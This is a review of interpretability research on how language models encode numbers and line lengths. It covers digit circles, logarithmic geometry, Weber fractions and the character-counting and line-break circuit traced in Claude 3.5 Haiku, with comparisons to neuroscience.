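The probes identified every digit correctly for 91 percent of the numbers outside the training set in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases were right less than 20 percent of the time, and a probe that placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on one circle found the exact value less than 1 percent of the time.

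The last comparison is somewhat biased against a magnitude code. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on their circle, while neighbouring numbers on the large circle are 0.18 degrees apart. An angular error of 3 degrees would leave a digit unchanged but shift the whole number by about 17. The result shows the large circle is imprecise, but the model could still represent approximate magnitude as well as the digits. Levy and Geva acknowledge that several representations may coexist.

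Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that digits are coded separately. Mistral 7B reads each digit as a separate token, and when they replaced the activation at one digit of 5,678, the model's sum changed as though only that digit had changed. This happened even though probes at the same position could read the value of all the preceding digits.

Digit circles depend on what a model has learned to do. In the addition models that Fu and colleagues trained, a circular probe identified the last digit correctly 84 percent of the time after training on nine-digit sums, but only 11 percent of the time after training on sums that always fitted in one token.

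### Numbers as strings

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. One was the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other. The other was a logarithmic distance,

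1 − exp(−|ln *x* − ln *y*|)

which is simply 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21 percent, and the two together explained 73 percent. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference reduced the total to 57 percent.

Edit distance explained 31 percent when the prompt marked the numbers as strings and 16 percent when it marked them as integers. The confusion also affected decisions. In one problem, the target concentration was 785 parts per million, and the model had to choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791. On problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits (here, 685) 37 percent of the time, whereas GPT-4o almost never did.

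### Representational similarity and the Weber fraction

The disagreement is partly about method, because a probe tests whether one direction carries the value, while a claim about spacing concerns the distances between all the numbers. Representational similarity analysis measures those distances directly. Researchers average the activations for each number, compute the distance between every pair of averages, and check how well the distances match a prediction. Linear spacing predicts a distance of |*a* − *b*| between *a* and *b*, and logarithmic spacing predicts |ln *a* − ln *b*|. Researchers usually measure the match with a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances matters.

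The pairs are not independent, because each number appears in many of them. For example, 26 numbers form 325 pairs, and each number appears in 25. A Mantel test allows for this by repeatedly shuffling the numbers' labels and counting how often the shuffled distances match the prediction as well as the real ones do. Because the method uses only distances, it can't show the tuning curves of individual units.

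The corresponding measure for behaviour is the Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference that an observer can reliably detect. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just distinguish 10 from 12, or 100 from 120. Weber's law holds if the fraction is the same at every magnitude.

### A test of Weber's law in language models

Cacioli used both measures in the Weber's-law study and registered the hypotheses, stimuli and success criteria before collecting any data. The two main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The stimuli covered three domains: 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each value appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 47 is a quantity", and the analysis used the average activation in each of the upper 16 layers.

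Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 96 combinations of model, domain and layer, with both distance measures Cacioli used. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, logarithmic distance explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance, while linear distance explained 14 to 32 percent. A more flexible power law had an exponent of about 0.01 for numbers, which makes it almost indistinguishable from a logarithm. For durations, the power law fitted better than the logarithm in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and layer.

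Cacioli also tested whether the geometry reflected the number of digits. Logarithmic magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variance in the distances, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the number of digits. This answers the main objection to using only powers of ten. The experiment hardly tests the digit circles, though, because 16 of the 26 numbers end in zero.

The logarithmic geometry agrees with the efficient-coding prediction for the frequencies of written numbers, which fall roughly as 1/*s*^0.77. But Cacioli did not train models on different distributions, so the study can't show that the frequencies cause the spacing.

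### Geometry without matching behaviour

To discourage models from comparing digits, Cacioli mixed number formats in the main behavioural task, asking, for example, whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as an exploratory comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, mixed formats | Accuracy, digits | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 99.9% | 0.20 |
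| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 50.0% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 99.9% | 0.18 |

People's Weber fractions for number are about 0.10 to 0.25, so one of the two registered models had a Weber fraction in the human range. Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio of the two numbers, as Weber's law predicts, while Mistral's depended more on their difference.

The resemblance to people is looser than the value of 0.20 suggests. Suppose that an observer places each number at its logarithm with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The chance of correctly comparing *a* with a larger number *b* is

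Φ(ln(*b*/*a*) / (√2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold is 75 percent correct, a common choice, then a Weber fraction of 0.20 implies that √2σ is 0.27. This observer would be right 57 percent of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and practically always at a ratio of 3. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75 to 89 percent over the same ratios. Many of its errors therefore can't come from confusing similar magnitudes, and some may come from misreading the expressions. The confidence interval for its Weber fraction was also wide, from 0.04 to 0.36.

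Mistral's failure on plain digits is probably an artefact of the prompt. With other prompts in the same study, both registered models were at least 97 percent correct, and the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9 percent in a later study by Cacioli. Cacioli instead attributes the failure to a missing link between the model's representation of magnitude and its answers. Mistral's Weber fraction may also depend on the prompt.

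Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, even though their activations for these quantities had logarithmic geometry. However, the stimuli mixed units, and Cacioli found that equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit. The registered plan was to repeat the analysis with a single unit in this situation, but Cacioli did not do so. Mixing units may also have helped to produce the logarithmic geometry. Seconds, minutes, hours and days cover successively longer ranges, so activations that reflected only the order of the units would look roughly logarithmic.

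A gap between decoding and behaviour also appears for plain numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear classifiers identified the larger number from the activations over 90 percent of the time in seven open models, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the single example in the prompt. The larger GPT-4.1 was right 94 percent of the time.

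The shared magnitude code in these models may be partly a product of the probe. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation explained over 99 percent of the variance in logarithmic magnitude. When Yuchi and colleagues applied a probe trained only on decimals to scientific notation, it explained 56 percent. A probe trained only on scientific notation explained 34 percent when applied to decimals.

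### Cacioli's intervention

To test whether the models use the logarithmic geometry, Cacioli shifted the activations along a direction that predicted log magnitude and measured the change in the probability of each answer. The registered version used plain digits, on which the models were nearly perfect, and did not produce the predicted effect. In an exploratory version with mixed formats, the shift at layer 5 of Llama changed the answer probability by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as random shifts did. At layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of random shifts. In Mistral the corresponding ratios were 2.9 and 2.3, but the effect itself fell from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.1.

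A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways, so the direction is not well defined. Cacioli checked that the largest principal component also tracked magnitude but did not test several alternative directions. Later layers may also use magnitude along directions that the intervention did not change.

Timing could explain the weak effect of late layers. In Zhu and colleagues' addition experiments, activations at the number tokens strongly affected the answer before layer 14, but after layer 20 only those at the last token did. If comparison works the same way, changing a number's representation at layer 23 would come too late to affect the answer. Yuchi and colleagues' findings also suggest that early layers are important. Models answered more accurately if probes worked better in their first three layers, even though those probes were still poor.

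### Jumps at 10 and 100

A smooth logarithmic curve would make the step from 9 to 10 slightly smaller than the step from 8 to 9. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found a jump there instead. In six models, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbours from 4 to 20. Cacioli compared the usual logarithmic prediction with one that adds a constant whenever two numbers have different lengths:

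*d* = |ln *a* − ln *b*| + λ

where λ is 1 if the lengths differ and 0 otherwise. The second version fitted better at every layer that Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. Crossing the boundary explained a further 5 to 27 percent of the variance, depending on the model.

Categorical perception is the tendency to distinguish two stimuli more easily when they belong to different categories. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory predicts something similar in trained networks, but categories alone do not seem to be enough to produce the jump, which was absent at 15 and between "cold" and "hot" temperatures. Only Gemma and Qwen could reliably report whether a number had one digit or two. The jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens, because Llama 3 encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens and still has it.

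The jump also affected the models' confidence. In five of the six models, the difference in score between the two answers was larger for pairs that crossed a boundary than for equally distant pairs that did not. When Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, the effect on confidence was again much larger at layer 5 than at layer 16.

The results around 100 are more relevant to the wider dispute because they show that a logarithm can fit well over three orders of magnitude and still describe nearby numbers badly. Between 70 and 130, the best correlation between logarithmic distance and the measured distances was only 0.14 to 0.44, depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 between 4 and 20. Adding the jump at 100 raised the correlations for 70 to 130 to between 0.32 and 0.68.

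This makes the rival findings easier to reconcile. Logarithmic magnitude seems to determine roughly where a number lies, while digits determine much of its relation to its neighbours. Together, magnitude and digits would form a nested code. The similarity ratings from Marjieh and colleagues show the same mixture. Štefánik and colleagues likewise argue that assessments of how accurately models encode numbers must account for the periodic structure of number embeddings.

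### Distance effects without a number line

In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people compare two digits faster when the digits differ more in value. This is called the distance effect. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) describes two related effects. In the size effect, people compare larger numbers more slowly, so 8 and 9 take longer than 1 and 2. The ratio effect combines the distance and size effects, with comparisons becoming slower as the ratio of the two numbers gets closer to 1. Psychologists have explained all three effects with a mental number line on which larger numbers lie closer together.

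Language models show similar effects in accuracy. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model compared three-digit numbers correctly 97 percent of the time when one was half the other, but 68 percent of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. Such effects are weak evidence for a logarithmic code. A distance effect can appear even when the code spaces numbers evenly.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, demonstrated this with small transformers. They learned the order of 10 to 20 arbitrary items from comparisons of adjacent items alone, then had to compare distant ones. At their best, the networks' item embeddings lay close to a line in the right order. If the model compares items by subtracting their positions, and adjacent items are γ apart, its evidence for the right answer is

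*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ = γ(*j* − *i*)

which grows with distance. The trained networks were indeed more confident about distant pairs. Singh proves that even spacing is the arrangement with the smallest embeddings, which the training method favours. One coordinate per item is enough, so the effect doesn't require a population of tuned units.

The effect may not require a common scale. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were highly accurate when the quantities were very different, but much less accurate when they were similar. For lengths that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, two simple cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 percent of the variance in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one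 answer. The lengths on a common logarithmic scale explained less than 4 percent. Close comparisons are hard because the cues often conflict, as they do for 110 cm and 1.2 m.

These models could usually compare lengths in different units, so Cacioli's chance-level results for time and space probably do not reflect a general inability. But Sasaki and colleagues' result gives a reason to doubt that the models use logarithmic geometry, where it exists, to compare such quantities.

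The geometry also changes with the task. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) recorded activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. Similarity between numbers fell with distance in all these tasks, but in Qwen2.5-Math the size effect varied between tasks. In that model, the directions that carried most of the variation in one task usually carried less than 20 percent of the variation in another, but the relations between the numbers stayed nearly the same. After rotating and rescaling the activations from one task to match another, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. A probe trained on one task could therefore fail on another even if the model arranges the numbers the same way in both.

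### What number neurons in monkeys add

In 2003 Nieder and Earl Miller plotted how often monkeys confused each number of dots with others, and compared the resulting curves with the tuning curves of prefrontal neurons. Both sets of curves were lopsided and widened with number on a linear scale, but became more symmetric and nearly constant in width on a logarithmic scale. Broader tuning at larger numbers gives a direct reason for the monkeys' larger errors there, because neighbouring numbers activate more of the same neurons.

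The evidence from transformers lacks this connection. Wu and colleagues found bell-shaped number neurons in 17 models but did not compare the widths of their tuning curves with the models' errors. Cacioli measured distances between average activations, but a logarithmic curve implies Weber's law only if individual activations vary around those averages by about the same amount all along the curve.

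Cacioli tested precision but defined it as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring averages. This measure assigns lower precision to numbers whose averages are further apart, even though those numbers are easier to distinguish. A better test would compute *d*′ for each pair of numbers across many sentences and compare it with the same model's accuracy on those pairs. If the model compares numbers using this code, it should make most of its errors in sentences where the activations for the two numbers are closest together.

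## A full circuit: attention heads that count characters and detect the end of a line

Most studies of number in language models describe a code but don't show how the model builds it or how later layers use it. Line breaking is an exception, because Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the lengths of individual tokens to the prediction of a line break. They also tested two of the intermediate quantities by intervening on them.

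The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The current line has 42 characters after the word "called". The next word, "aluminum.", would add ten, counting the space before it and the full stop, and bring the line to 52. Haiku assigns a probability of 0.79 to the newline, the token that ends a line.

The passage doesn't state its line width, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. Each line must fit within the width, but would exceed it if the next word were added. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their dataset with the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. Its first line has 34 characters and would have had 42 with the next word, "fathers", so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters and would have had 42 with the word "a", so the width must be 40 or 41. This helps explain how Haiku can predict line breaks well by the third line.

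### The quantities in the circuit

The researchers started with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They used it to identify the following quantities.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last newline | 42 | Tokens of the current line, from the first layers |
| Line width | About 50 | Newline tokens |
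| Characters remaining | 8 | From about a third of the way through the model |
| Length of the next word | 10 | Late layers, together with characters remaining |

The features were hard to interpret from text examples alone. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after computing their tuning curves on artificially wrapped text. They also had not expected the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens, which is one reason their first attempts with probes failed.

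### How precise the count is

Two or three of Haiku's ten count features are active for most character counts. The ten features' contributions alone closely reproduce the model's average curve in six dimensions, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

The linear probe's R² of 0.985 still corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters, assuming that every line width contributes the same amount of text, which gives the counts in the dataset a standard deviation of about 33. Gurnee and colleagues also trained classification probes, which compute a separate score for each count from 1 to 150. After layer 1 (the second layer, because the numbering starts at 0), these probes had a similar typical error of 5 characters.

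An error of 5 characters is large for this task, because the word in the example would fit if the line were only 2 characters shorter. If the errors were normally distributed and later layers didn't improve the estimate, the model would make the wrong prediction about a third of the time in such cases. The error at 42 characters is probably smaller than the average over all counts, since the receptive fields are narrower there. The next few layers also sharpen the code.

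### How one head could count

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and an average doesn't determine a total. If a head spread its attention evenly over the tokens in a line and copied their lengths, its output would be the average token length, which is about the same for a line of 9 tokens as for a line of 18.

Haiku's counting heads avoid this problem by using the last newline as an attention sink, a token that receives whatever attention the head doesn't give to others. Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified head. Each token since the newline receives attention α, so after *j* tokens the newline receives 1 − α*j*. The head copies nothing from the newline. From every other token it copies a vector that always has the same direction and whose length is the token's number of characters, ℓ. The total output has length

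α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) = α × character count

With α = 0.05, nine tokens totalling 42 characters leave 0.55 of the attention on the newline and produce an output of length 2.1. The method stops working after 1/α tokens, or 20 here, because the attention on the newline has then fallen to zero. It also places all the counts along a straight line, which leaves neighbouring counts close together.

### How Haiku's heads divide the work

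The heads in layer 0 follow the same principle but cover different parts of the line. For the first *s* tokens after a newline, a head attends only to the newline. It then spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens. Both numbers vary from head to head.

Tokens average about 4 characters, so the attention pattern alone gives a rough estimate of the count. While a head attends only to the newline, its output favours counts around 4*s*. Once its attention has left the newline completely, the line must have at least about *s* + *r* tokens, and the output favours counts around 4(*s* + *r*). The OV weights then correct the estimate according to whether the tokens the head attends to are longer or shorter than average.

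The token embeddings already contain the information for this correction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length and found that lengths from 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle in two dimensions, with an oscillation in a third. They also found overlapping features for short, medium and long tokens. These features miss some common tokens, perhaps because the dictionary has features for those specific tokens that also account for their length.

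L0H1, a head in layer 0, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line and then to the previous four to eight tokens. Its output depends on where it attends.

| What L0H1 attends to | Effect on the estimated count |
|---|---|
| Only the newline | Favours 5 to 20, suppresses 30 to 80 |
| Tokens of average length, not the newline | Favours about 40 |
| Short tokens (under 4 characters), not the newline | Shifts towards 10 to 35, away from counts above 40 |
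| Long tokens (5 characters or more), not the newline | Shifts towards counts above 40, away from 10 to 35 |
| The newline and other tokens | A mixture of these effects |

A line of 42 characters has about nine tokens of average length, so by the word "called" this head should no longer be attending to the newline, and its output should favour a count near 40. Its output would be about the same on a line of 100 characters, so the model needs other heads to distinguish the two lines.

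### From straight lines to a curve

The output of each important head in layer 0 lies almost on a straight line in activation space. The sum of these outputs is a curve because they change at different counts. Suppose one head moves the sum to the right as the count rises from 10 to 40, and another moves it upwards as the count rises from 40 to 80. The path of the sum then has a corner at 40. If the two ranges overlap, the corner becomes a smooth bend. More heads writing in other directions add more bends.

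A head cannot easily produce such a curve by itself. For a given attention pattern, its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so most of the curvature must come from those vectors or from combining several heads. Heads in layer 1 can read the curve that layer 0 produced, as well as the token lengths, so their individual outputs are curved. Adding these outputs makes the estimate sharper.

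Gurnee and colleagues measured the improvement by predicting the count from the heads' outputs alone. Five heads in layer 0 gave an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across layers 0 and 1 gave 0.97. Under the earlier assumption about line widths, these R² values correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 6 characters.

The account leaves out the MLPs, so it does not cover the whole computation. The omission is reasonable because attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much as MLPs do. The classification probes read the full residual stream, including anything the MLPs add.

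### A population code made of heads

The counting heads are better evidence for a population code than the ten features are. A dictionary can divide a curve into overlapping ranges even when the model has no corresponding parts, but attention heads are parts of the model, and each one computes its own attention weights. No single head in layer 0 can represent the whole range of counts precisely, but together they predict the count well.

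These heads resemble place cells less than the features do. The output of a head in layer 0 changes over part of the range and then levels off, so the closest counterparts in the brain may be the monotonic number neurons in monkeys and pigeons. A row of place-like features appears only when a dictionary describes the sum of the heads. Later components also read that sum, so the features aren't wrong, but the shape of the features' tuning curves doesn't show how the model built the code.

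Attention heads probably also work jointly to encode things other than counts. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse replacements for attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature in a replacement could use a combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A dictionary trained on two layers' heads together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries.

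These preliminary results suggest that attention heads often work together to move information. They don't show that the heads usually divide up the range of a quantity, the way Haiku's heads do, because several heads could also share a feature by all doing the same thing.

### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline token, Haiku represents the length in characters of the line that has just ended. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, then compare this length with the current character count. The current token's query contains the count *i*, and the keys from earlier newlines contain the line width *k*.

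Both quantities lie on rippling curves, and a boundary head's QK weights rotate one curve relative to the other. The effect is easiest to see for a single wave of frequency ω, where the count has the angle ω*i* and the width has the angle ω*k*. If the head rotates one by ωε relative to the other, its attention score is proportional to

cos ω(*k* − *i* − ε)

This is largest when *k* − *i* = ε, meaning the line has ε characters left, so the same weights work for every line width. The actual curves combine several waves, which makes the peak sharper.

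To check for this rotation, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for every count and every line width, then compared their directions. In the residual stream, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for the same width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After the probes passed through a boundary head's weights, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width, and the similarity reached almost 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no relation between the two sets of probes, so projecting them into a head's small query and key space does not generally produce this alignment.

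The low similarity between the count and the width in the residual stream is probably useful, because a component that reads one could easily pick up the other if both used the same directions. Boundary heads can still align the two when the model needs to compare them.

Ringing in the curves also produces smaller peaks in the attention scores at the wrong distances. These peaks do little harm because the conversion from scores to attention weights is exponential. If the main peak has a score of 10 and a smaller peak has a score of 2, the smaller peak receives about 3,000 times less weight.

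The mechanism does not depend on the kind of separator. When lines end in double newlines or vertical bars, for example, the QK weights make the same comparison, and the OV weights copy information about which separator to use.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's output depends on how much attention it gives to the newline. This attention rises to a peak and then falls as the end of the line approaches, so two different distances can produce the same output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the head they call head 0 has similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The difference matters for a ten-character word, which fits only when 17 remain.

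A motor cortex neuron has the same ambiguity, because it fires equally for movements on either side of its preferred direction. In both cases, other units with different peaks can separate the two values. Haiku has at least three boundary heads in one layer, each with a different offset.

| Head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
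| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

The outputs of heads 1 and 2 both change a lot between distances of 5 and 17, so they separate the two. With 8 characters remaining, as in the example, the outputs of heads 0 and 2 change quickly, while head 1 contributes less precision. A unit is most useful where its response is steep rather than where it peaks, as in the theory of Fisher information.

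Each head's output again lies almost along a straight line, and the outputs sum to a curve with 92 percent of its variance in two dimensions. The curve spaces neighbouring distances about evenly, although no single head does. Several layers contain sets of about three boundary heads with similar offsets, so the model makes the comparison more than once.

The offsets can be in either direction. Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of three boundary heads and found that one aligned each count with the same width, one with a larger width and one with a smaller width. The third head's response should peak only when the line is already too long, but the head can still help before then because its response rises as the line fills up.

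### Predicting the line break

The boundary heads activate features for the number of characters remaining, whatever the next word is. Later features combine this number with the length of the word the model is about to predict. In the attribution graph for the example, the most influential feature responds when the next word would exceed the line width. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs were a feature for predicting "aluminum" and one for being close to the end of the line.

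Haiku also has features with the opposite effect, which lower the probability of a newline when the next word only just fits. Some features of both kinds also lower the probability of long words in general. This makes sense because, if the model's prediction of the next word is wrong, whatever comes next on the line must still be short enough to fit.

To see how the model combines the two numbers, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90 percent of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each next-token length from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in almost perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved. The model can therefore place *i* characters remaining and a next-token length of *j* at roughly the point (*i*, *j*) on a plane. It should break the line when *j* is greater than *i*, and a straight boundary separates those points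 from the rest. (The paper gives the condition as *i* − *j* ≥ 0, apparently with the sign reversed.) The example lies at (8, 10), on the side where the line should break.

Perpendicular directions keep the two numbers distinct. If the model added both to the same coordinate, (8, 10) and (10, 8) would each give 18, although only one requires a line break. A model could also store just the difference *j* − *i*, which is enough to decide whether to break the line but loses the separate values.

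On ordinary text, a classifier fitted to the averages separated positions followed by a newline from other positions with an AUC of 0.91. This means it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one position of each kind, 91 percent of the time. The classifier inherits some of the remaining error from the model's prediction of the next word, and some comes from using only three dimensions.

Comparing one predicted word with the space left is a shortcut. A model could instead consider all plausible next words, and give the newline the total probability of those too long to fit. To test whether Haiku does this, Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two were quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to use this more general method.

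The length of a line is also useful after the break. If a line ended 8 characters short of the limit, the next word must have been too long for that space. Haiku has a family of features that represent how much space was left when a line ended, which would help it predict the first word of the next line.

### Intervening on the count and on the space left

When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions that carry the character count in one early layer of Haiku, the model's prediction error increased greatly only at line breaks. They compared this effect with that of ablating the same number of random directions.

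Removing a subspace can also remove unrelated features that overlap with it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it less serious here because the count is active at nearly every token, which makes its directions a poor place to store anything else. Removing the subspace mainly affected newlines, which supports their view.

The researchers also replaced the character count at the end of the example in three neighbouring early layers. The attribution graph showed that the model also used the count at the previous word, "also", so they changed that count too, keeping it 6 characters lower than the one at the end. The word "aluminum." fits if the line so far has 40 characters or fewer. Replacing only the part of the vector in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

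The same experiments also worked on the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining. Removing this subspace mainly affected the prediction of newlines, and substituting in the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the probability of a newline in the example. The model therefore uses both the count and the result of comparing it with the line width.

These substitutions keep the activations close to the curve, unlike increasing a single feature, but they don't test every step. Gurnee and colleagues changed whole subspaces rather than individual counting heads, so we don't yet know whether silencing one head would mostly cause errors in the range that head covers. They also didn't intervene on the late geometry that separates words that fit from words that don't.

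### An illusion that follows from the mechanism

An explanation of a circuit is more credible if it predicts failures on new inputs. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what else the counting heads do and found that some respond to "@@". In the output of git, a program that tracks changes to code, it can make sense to count characters from this string instead of from the last newline. In such text, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@".

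Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the lines. The heads divided their attention between the previous newline and "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads or converging lines change how long a line looks to people.

As a control, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions, half of them a single character repeated. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than different ones. The few pairs with a large effect mostly came from code, such as ">>", "}}" and ";|". Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

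This correlation supports the claim that the heads' attention matters, but it doesn't prove that the distraction caused every failure. A pair of code symbols could also make the model less certain that the passage is prose with a fixed width. If the model measured an earlier line from "@@", it would underestimate the width and should be more likely to break the current line, but it was less likely to. The insertion may also have lowered the count for the current line or made the width less certain, which could explain the difference.

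A second task makes the counting explanation more plausible. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, inserting "@@" changed its answer, whichever order the options came in. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line, as it would if it counted from "@@".

### How good the comparison with place cells is

Place fields widen with distance from a boundary, much as Haiku's count features widen with distance from the last newline. Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded 629 place cells in five rats as they explored boxes of up to 8.75 square metres. Place fields were small and numerous near the walls, and larger and further apart in the middle. The two effects balanced, so about 15 percent of the cells were active at any given location.

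The number of active features in Haiku is also fairly steady along the line, but this is only weak evidence of a resemblance, because training a sparse dictionary tends to produce this steadiness. Place fields become narrow again near the opposite wall, while Haiku's features keep widening as the count grows. Another difference is that about 85 percent of the rats' cells had more than one field across all the boxes, whereas each of Haiku's ten features has only one.

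The reasons for the widening may differ as well. Tanni and colleagues found that place-cell activity changed fastest near the walls, where the rat's view also changed fastest. Haiku has no view of the page, so its widening more likely comes from errors in the token lengths that accumulate along the line.

Boundary cells may be a better comparison even for the character count, which is a distance from a boundary, the last newline. On a track of fixed length, a cell that marks a place and a cell that marks a distance from the starting wall would fire identically. Experimenters can tell them apart by changing the length of the track or moving the animal to another box. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, describes place cells that changed their firing patterns completely between differently shaped environments, while boundary cells recorded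 at the same time kept their preferred distances and directions.

Line widths in Haiku's dataset vary from 15 to 150 characters, which is a similar manipulation. The three features that respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters kept that range at different widths, although the strength of their responses varied. In this respect, they resemble boundary cells tied to the start of the line more than place cells.

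### How good the comparison with boundary cells is

Gurnee and colleagues compare boundary cells only with the features that respond to the number of characters remaining. They cite the entorhinal cells that fire along the edges of an enclosure, but the neighbouring subiculum is a closer match. Muessig, Ribeiro Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood*, classed 187 of 517 subiculum neurons from four adult rats as boundary vector cells. Most preferred short distances, but some preferred up to half the width of the box, and cells that preferred longer distances had broader tuning. Haiku's features also cover a range of distances from the line limit, whereas the entorhinal cells mainly fire close to an edge.

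The wall is present when a rat's boundary cell fires, but the end of the line is not in the text yet, so Haiku has to infer it from earlier lines. A closer counterpart may be vector trace cells, which Lever describes as a type of boundary cell that also has a memory for distances and directions.

The order of the computation is also different. In the model that predicted boundary cells, a place cell adds up inputs from several boundary cells and fires if the total is high enough, so the position code comes from distances to walls. In Haiku, the heads first compute the position in the line and the line width, then compare them to get the distance to the limit. Someone who used the hippocampal model as a guide to Haiku would have looked for boundary features too early in the network.

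Lever recalls that the prediction of boundary cells guided the experiments that tested it. Adding a barrier gave these cells a second firing field at the expected distance, but he found the evidence from a gap in the floor more convincing. When he pushed two tables 13 centimetres apart, cells that responded to walls also gained a field at the new drop, even though rats explore drops and walls very differently.

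The comparison with Haiku did not guide the research in this way. Gurnee and colleagues found the first boundary head by following an attribution graph, in which the main interaction was between a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. They mention boundary cells only at the end of their account of the discovery, as a parallel. After finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted from the geometry that other heads would be needed for the output to curve. They also correctly predicted the "@@" illusion from what the heads attend to.

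A general lesson from population coding would also have led to the first of these predictions, since a single unit with a peaked response cannot distinguish values below its peak from values above it. The more specific analogies could still suggest new experiments. The "@@" test resembles Lever's barrier because it adds a second point to measure distance from. If the feature for 35 to 55 characters became active again 35 to 55 characters after "@@", it would behave like a boundary cell with a second field. Gurnee and colleagues report the effect of "@@" on attention and predictions, but not on the count features.

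### What the analysis leaves open

The explanation of the final step is less complete than that of the counting. Words often consist of several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a straight boundary between the averages cannot fully explain how the model handles such words. Punctuation can also matter. If the example's line had 41 characters, a space and "aluminum" would bring it to exactly 50, leaving no room for the full stop. A model that treats the full stop as a separate token would need to account for it before starting the word.

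They also did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty about its own count, several likely next words of different lengths, or documents whose line width changes. They did not study special cases such as links and footnote commands either, where the characters in the source differ from those on the page. Haiku's weights are not public, so they released attribution graphs of the same task for two open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has since looked for the count in other open models.

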